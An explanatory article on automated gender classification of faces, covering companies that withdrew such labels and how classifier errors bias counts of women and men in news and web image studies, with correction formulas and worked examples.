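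They also want to forbid using the output to grant or refuse a service. In one of their examples, Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman, joined Giggle, an app for women that checked users' photographs automatically. The software accepted her as a woman, but a person later reviewed her picture and blocked her. The mistake was the reviewer's, so replacing software with human judgment isn't always a solution. Forbidding such uses would also remove the reason to cheat, for instance by claiming to be a woman to get a cheaper ticket.

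A program could instead ask people for their gender, an objection that Quaresmini and Zanotti discuss themselves. For most apps this seems the better choice, because it is cheaper and doesn't misgender anyone first. The five-second limit is also a weakness, since a misclassified person who doesn't notice the question keeps the wrong label. Correction also requires the person to be present, so the proposal can't help with archives or news photographs.

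### Companies that withdrew gender labels

Several large companies have stopped offering gender classification:

- **Google** told developers in February 2020 that its Cloud Vision service would no longer label people "man" or "woman" and would use "person" instead. Its reason was that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance.
- **IBM** announced in June 2020, in a letter to the US Congress, that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or face analysis software. This ended its gender labels too, although its letter was mainly about surveillance and racial profiling.
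- **Microsoft** announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that infer gender, age and emotional state. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023.

Amazon kept its gender label after the dispute. In its documentation, Amazon describes the label as a prediction based on how a face looks in a particular picture, and tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity. The withdrawals don't affect free tools such as DeepFace, which anyone who has downloaded them can keep using.

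## Counting women and men in large photo collections

Jia and colleagues used their classifiers to measure how often the news shows women and men. This requires only an accurate share of women among all the faces, not a correct label for each person. The share can be accurate even when many labels are wrong, as long as about as many women are labelled as men as men are labelled as women. If these errors don't balance, the share can be off by several percentage points even when 90% of the labels are right.

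### Six months of news photographs

The first study, from 2015, covered 885,573 articles over four months. Jia and colleagues discarded pictures, such as logos, that appeared with ten or more articles, and classified the largest face in each remaining picture. Politics had roughly four male faces for every female one, and only fashion had more women than men.

The larger 2016 study covers 2,353,652 English-language articles from more than 950 news outlets. Jia and colleagues took the main picture the outlet chose for each article and found a face in 472,186 of them. They also extracted 2,171,239 mentions of people from the text and used software to assign a gender to each person.

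Men made up 69.6% of the faces and 77.0% of the people mentioned in the text. Outside fashion, the male share of faces ranged from 59.3% in entertainment to 79.9% in politics. The female share was higher in images than in text at more than 96% of the outlets and in every topic except politics. The researchers conclude that women are more likely to appear in a news picture than in the text.

The two news studies cite the classifier's 96.37% accuracy on LFW, but neither reports its accuracy on their own news pictures. Even the 2015 test under "realistic conditions" used rescaled LFW photographs. LFW is a better substitute than most collections because it also consists of news photographs. But its creators removed false detections by hand, and neither news study mentions doing this, so their counts may include things that aren't faces.

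### Correcting a count

Let p be the true share of women among the detected faces, S the classifier's accuracy on women and T its accuracy on men. The faces labelled "female" are the women it gets right and the men it gets wrong, so their share is

q = pS + (1 − p)(1 − T)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − T)) / (S + T − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes it as the standard correction for a classifier with two outputs.

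In politics, the classifier labelled 20.1% of faces "female" (q = 0.201). If it was 96.37% accurate on both women and men, the true share of women, p, is 0.1647/0.9274, or 17.8%. Of 1,000 faces, 201 would be labelled "female", about 171 of them women and 30 of them men. If both accuracies were only 90%, p would be 12.6%, and 87 of the 201 would be men.

When both genders have the same error rate e, the formula simplifies to

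q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Equal error rates for women and men pull the estimated share of each towards one half. When most faces are male, more men than women are mislabelled, so the count of women comes out too high. Overestimating the share of women in news images favours the study's main finding. It also makes the agreement across 96% of outlets weaker evidence, since the same classifier would bias the result in the same direction at nearly all of them.

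If 30% of the people are women, the errors cancel out when the error rate for women is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the rate for men. The ratio for Shan's classifiers is close to this. Jia and colleagues describe their classifier as balanced, so it isn't natural to assume that its errors cancel out here.

The correction works only if S and T are the same in the photographs being counted as in the test photographs, an assumption that *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states explicitly. An impossible result shows that the assumed accuracies are wrong. With 75% accuracy on both genders, for example, the formula gives −9.8% women in politics, so the classifier must have been more accurate than that.

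### Which differences errors could explain

About 2.9% of the text labels are wrong too, according to the researchers' hand check. The table uses the same formula for images and text, assuming equal error rates for women and men.

| Share of women | All | Entertainment | Politics | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, as counted | 30.4% | 40.7% | 20.1% | 63.9% |
| Images, if 96.37% accurate | 28.9% | 40.0% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
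| Images, if 90% accurate | 25.5% | 38.4% | 12.6% | 67.4% |
| Text, as counted | 23.0% | 30.5% | over 20.1% | 54.1% |
| Text, if 97.1% accurate | 21.3% | 29.3% | over 18.3% | 54.4% |

The overall difference between images and text remains even if the classifier is only 90% accurate. The classifier would have to mislabel 14% of the faces to produce the whole difference, or 16% after correcting the text. In entertainment it would have to mislabel 26–28%, more than seven times its error rate on LFW, so classification errors are very unlikely to explain the difference there.

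Equal error rates can't explain any of the difference in fashion, where women are the majority, because the errors lower women's measured share and make the gap look smaller than it is. Correcting the images for these errors also widens the gap in politics, the one exception, where women's share was already lower in images than in text.

The gap between women's share of faces and their share of people in the text is less certain in sports than its size suggests. Women made up 8.5% of the people in the text and at least 20.1% of the faces, a larger gap than in entertainment. But a classifier error rate of 14% could produce a gap of that minimum size, because there are so many men to mislabel as women. Helmets and motion blur may well make sports pictures harder to classify. The gap is also doubtful at some outlets. At News.com.au, women made up 34.9% of faces and 30.2% of people in the text.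 If the classifier is 90% accurate for both genders, the corrected figure for faces is 31.1%, close to the text figure.

The worst case for the study is a classifier that mislabels only men. Mislabelling about 10% of the men could then explain the overall difference before correcting the text, and mislabelling 15% could explain the difference in entertainment. The LFW results don't suggest that the classifier errs this way, but only a check of the news pictures could rule it out.

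Comparisons between topics are safer than comparisons between images and text. If a classifier has the same error rates on two topics, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by S + T − 1, where S and T are the shares of women and men it classifies correctly. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows the same relationship in drug discovery. At 96.37% accuracy, the measured 20.6-point difference between entertainment and politics would correspond to a true difference of 22.2 points. Such errors can hide a difference between topics but can't create one. They could create a difference between images and text, because different programs, with different errors, count the two.

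### Checking the photographs being counted

For *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) looked for faces in 244,038 hours of footage from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, sampling one frame every three seconds. Excluding commercials, their classifier labelled 72.5 million faces female (28.9%) and 178.4 million male. They checked the classifier on the same footage by labelling 6,000 randomly chosen faces by hand.

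| Label assigned by hand | Classifier: female | Classifier: male | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female (1,891) | 1,773 | 118 | 93.8% |
| Male (4,109) | 51 | 4,058 | 98.8% |

The classifier's error rate was five times as high for women as for men, so the raw count of women was too low. The formula raises women's share to 29.9%. Hong and colleagues instead estimated how many labels of each kind were wrong, and moved 5.0 million faces from male to female and 2.0 million the other way. They report 76.5 million women, or 30.4%, but they made an addition error. The correct figures are 75.5 million and 30.1%.

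If the Bristol classifier had the same two error rates, the true share of women in its news pictures would be 31.5%, and the gap between images and text would be larger than reported. Classification errors can therefore exaggerate or understate the main finding, depending on which gender the classifier mislabels more.

The hand-labelled faces alone also give an estimate, 31.5% women with a margin of 1.2 points. As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out, a random sample is enough for an unbiased estimate, and the classifier makes it more precise. Combining the 6,000 labels with the full counts narrows the margin to about 0.4 points. The combined estimate is somewhat lower than the sample's, perhaps because the sample included commercials. Even 1,000 hand-labelled faces from the Bristol news pictures would have given a margin of 2.8 points, small enough to test the overall gap of 7.4 points.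 Labelling them would have taken less than an hour at three seconds per face.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) counted faces in about 123,000 pictures that the *New York Times* and Fox News published between 2012 and 2022. Men made up 89% of the people in Fox's sports pictures and 81.5% in the *Times*'s. Five people checked 200 pictures per group, and their majority vote matched the model's gender label in 98% of cases.

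How to use that 98% depends on how the researchers drew the sample. If they picked 200 pictures labelled "female" and 200 labelled "male", as their description suggests, 98% is the share of labels that are right. The correction then raises the share of women in Fox's sports pictures from the raw 11% to 0.11 × 0.98 + 0.89 × 0.02, or 12.6%. If they had picked 200 women and 200 men, the 98% would stand for S and T, and the formula would lower the share to 9.4%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, notes that, in general, the sampling method determines which error rates a check can measure. It adds that the margin of error around the corrected share must be wider because the error rates are themselves estimates.

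Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, collected pictures from four search engines, labelled them with Amazon's Rekognition and had an assistant check every label. Of 3,237 different pictures with a face, Rekognition labelled 125 men as female and missed 52 of the 1,535 women. Its count of women was therefore about 5% too high, whereas the cable news classifier's was too low. The researchers corrected the false labels before comparing the search engines.

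### Human coders and a different result

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google pictures for each of 3,495 categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". In their main analysis, three people labelled each face. They found that women were less visible in images than in text, and that on average about 57% of the faces in a category were male.

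This is the opposite of the Bristol finding, but both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. The Bristol study used news illustrations and measured how many women the text mentioned, while this one used pictures from search results and measured how closely a category's name is associated with words like "she" and "he".

The measured underrepresentation of women increased when the researchers replaced the human coders with a deep learning classifier. If the classifier had mislabelled women and men at equal rates, the measured underrepresentation would have decreased, so it probably mislabelled women more often than men, as the cable news classifier did.

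In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) later examined age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women appeared younger than men whether the labels came from human coders, classifiers or celebrities' public records. These sources have very different errors, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a larger sample from any one of them.

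### What a larger sample can't fix

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) analysed 79,902 faces from a large web collection and gives a margin of error of 0.51 percentage points for the smaller of its two samples. This margin covers only sampling error, which a larger sample would reduce. It does not cover error from the classifier's mistakes, which would remain however many faces were sampled. For example, if 35% of the faces were women's and the classifier mislabelled 5% of each gender, the count would come out at 36.5%, an error about three times the stated margin.

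Errors also don't average out when the same person appears repeatedly. The most-shown presenter in the cable news study was on screen for 1,782 hours, or about 2.1 million sampled faces. Consistently mislabelling one such person would shift the overall share of women by almost a percentage point.

A small check of the labels can be enough to support a large effect. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 AI-generated pictures of people in various occupations, and 76.4% were labelled male. DeepFace has a poor record with generated women, so the result needed a check. One author checked 50 pictures and agreed with 48 of the labels. If half the people were women, at least 26.4% of the labels would have to be wrong, or about 13 in a typical sample of 50. Finding only two makes an even split very unlikely overall, but 50 pictures are far too few to confirm the figures for each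 occupation and image generator.

Faces that the detector misses can also affect a count. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the share of male faces for each of 36,124 Google Images search terms. Its main analysis gives a term with no detected faces a male share of zero, the same value as a term whose pictures show only women. Other versions of the analysis avoid this problem by leaving out terms with fewer than 10 or 20 faces.

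### Decisions about individuals

Suppose a collection shows 300 women and 700 men, and a classifier correctly labels 93% of the women and 97% of the men. It labels 21 women as male and 21 men as female. The totals are still 300 and 700, but 42 people have the wrong label. The correction formula can't identify them because it uses only totals.

For a decision about one person, such as whether to admit her to an app for women, the relevant number is the chance of an error for someone like her. At 96.37% accuracy, an app with 10,000 female applicants would turn away 363 of them. The risk can be much higher for some groups, as it was for trans men in a 2019 test of commercial services. If a group makes up a tiny share of the people in news photographs, mislabelling its members hardly affects a count of women and men, however often it happens.

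A confidence threshold can help with individual decisions, because a person can review the uncertain cases. But dropping those cases from a count can bias the result. In a collection of 300 women and 700 men, for example, dropping 20% of the women and 5% of the men as uncertain reduces the share of women from 30% to 26.5%, even if every remaining label is correct.
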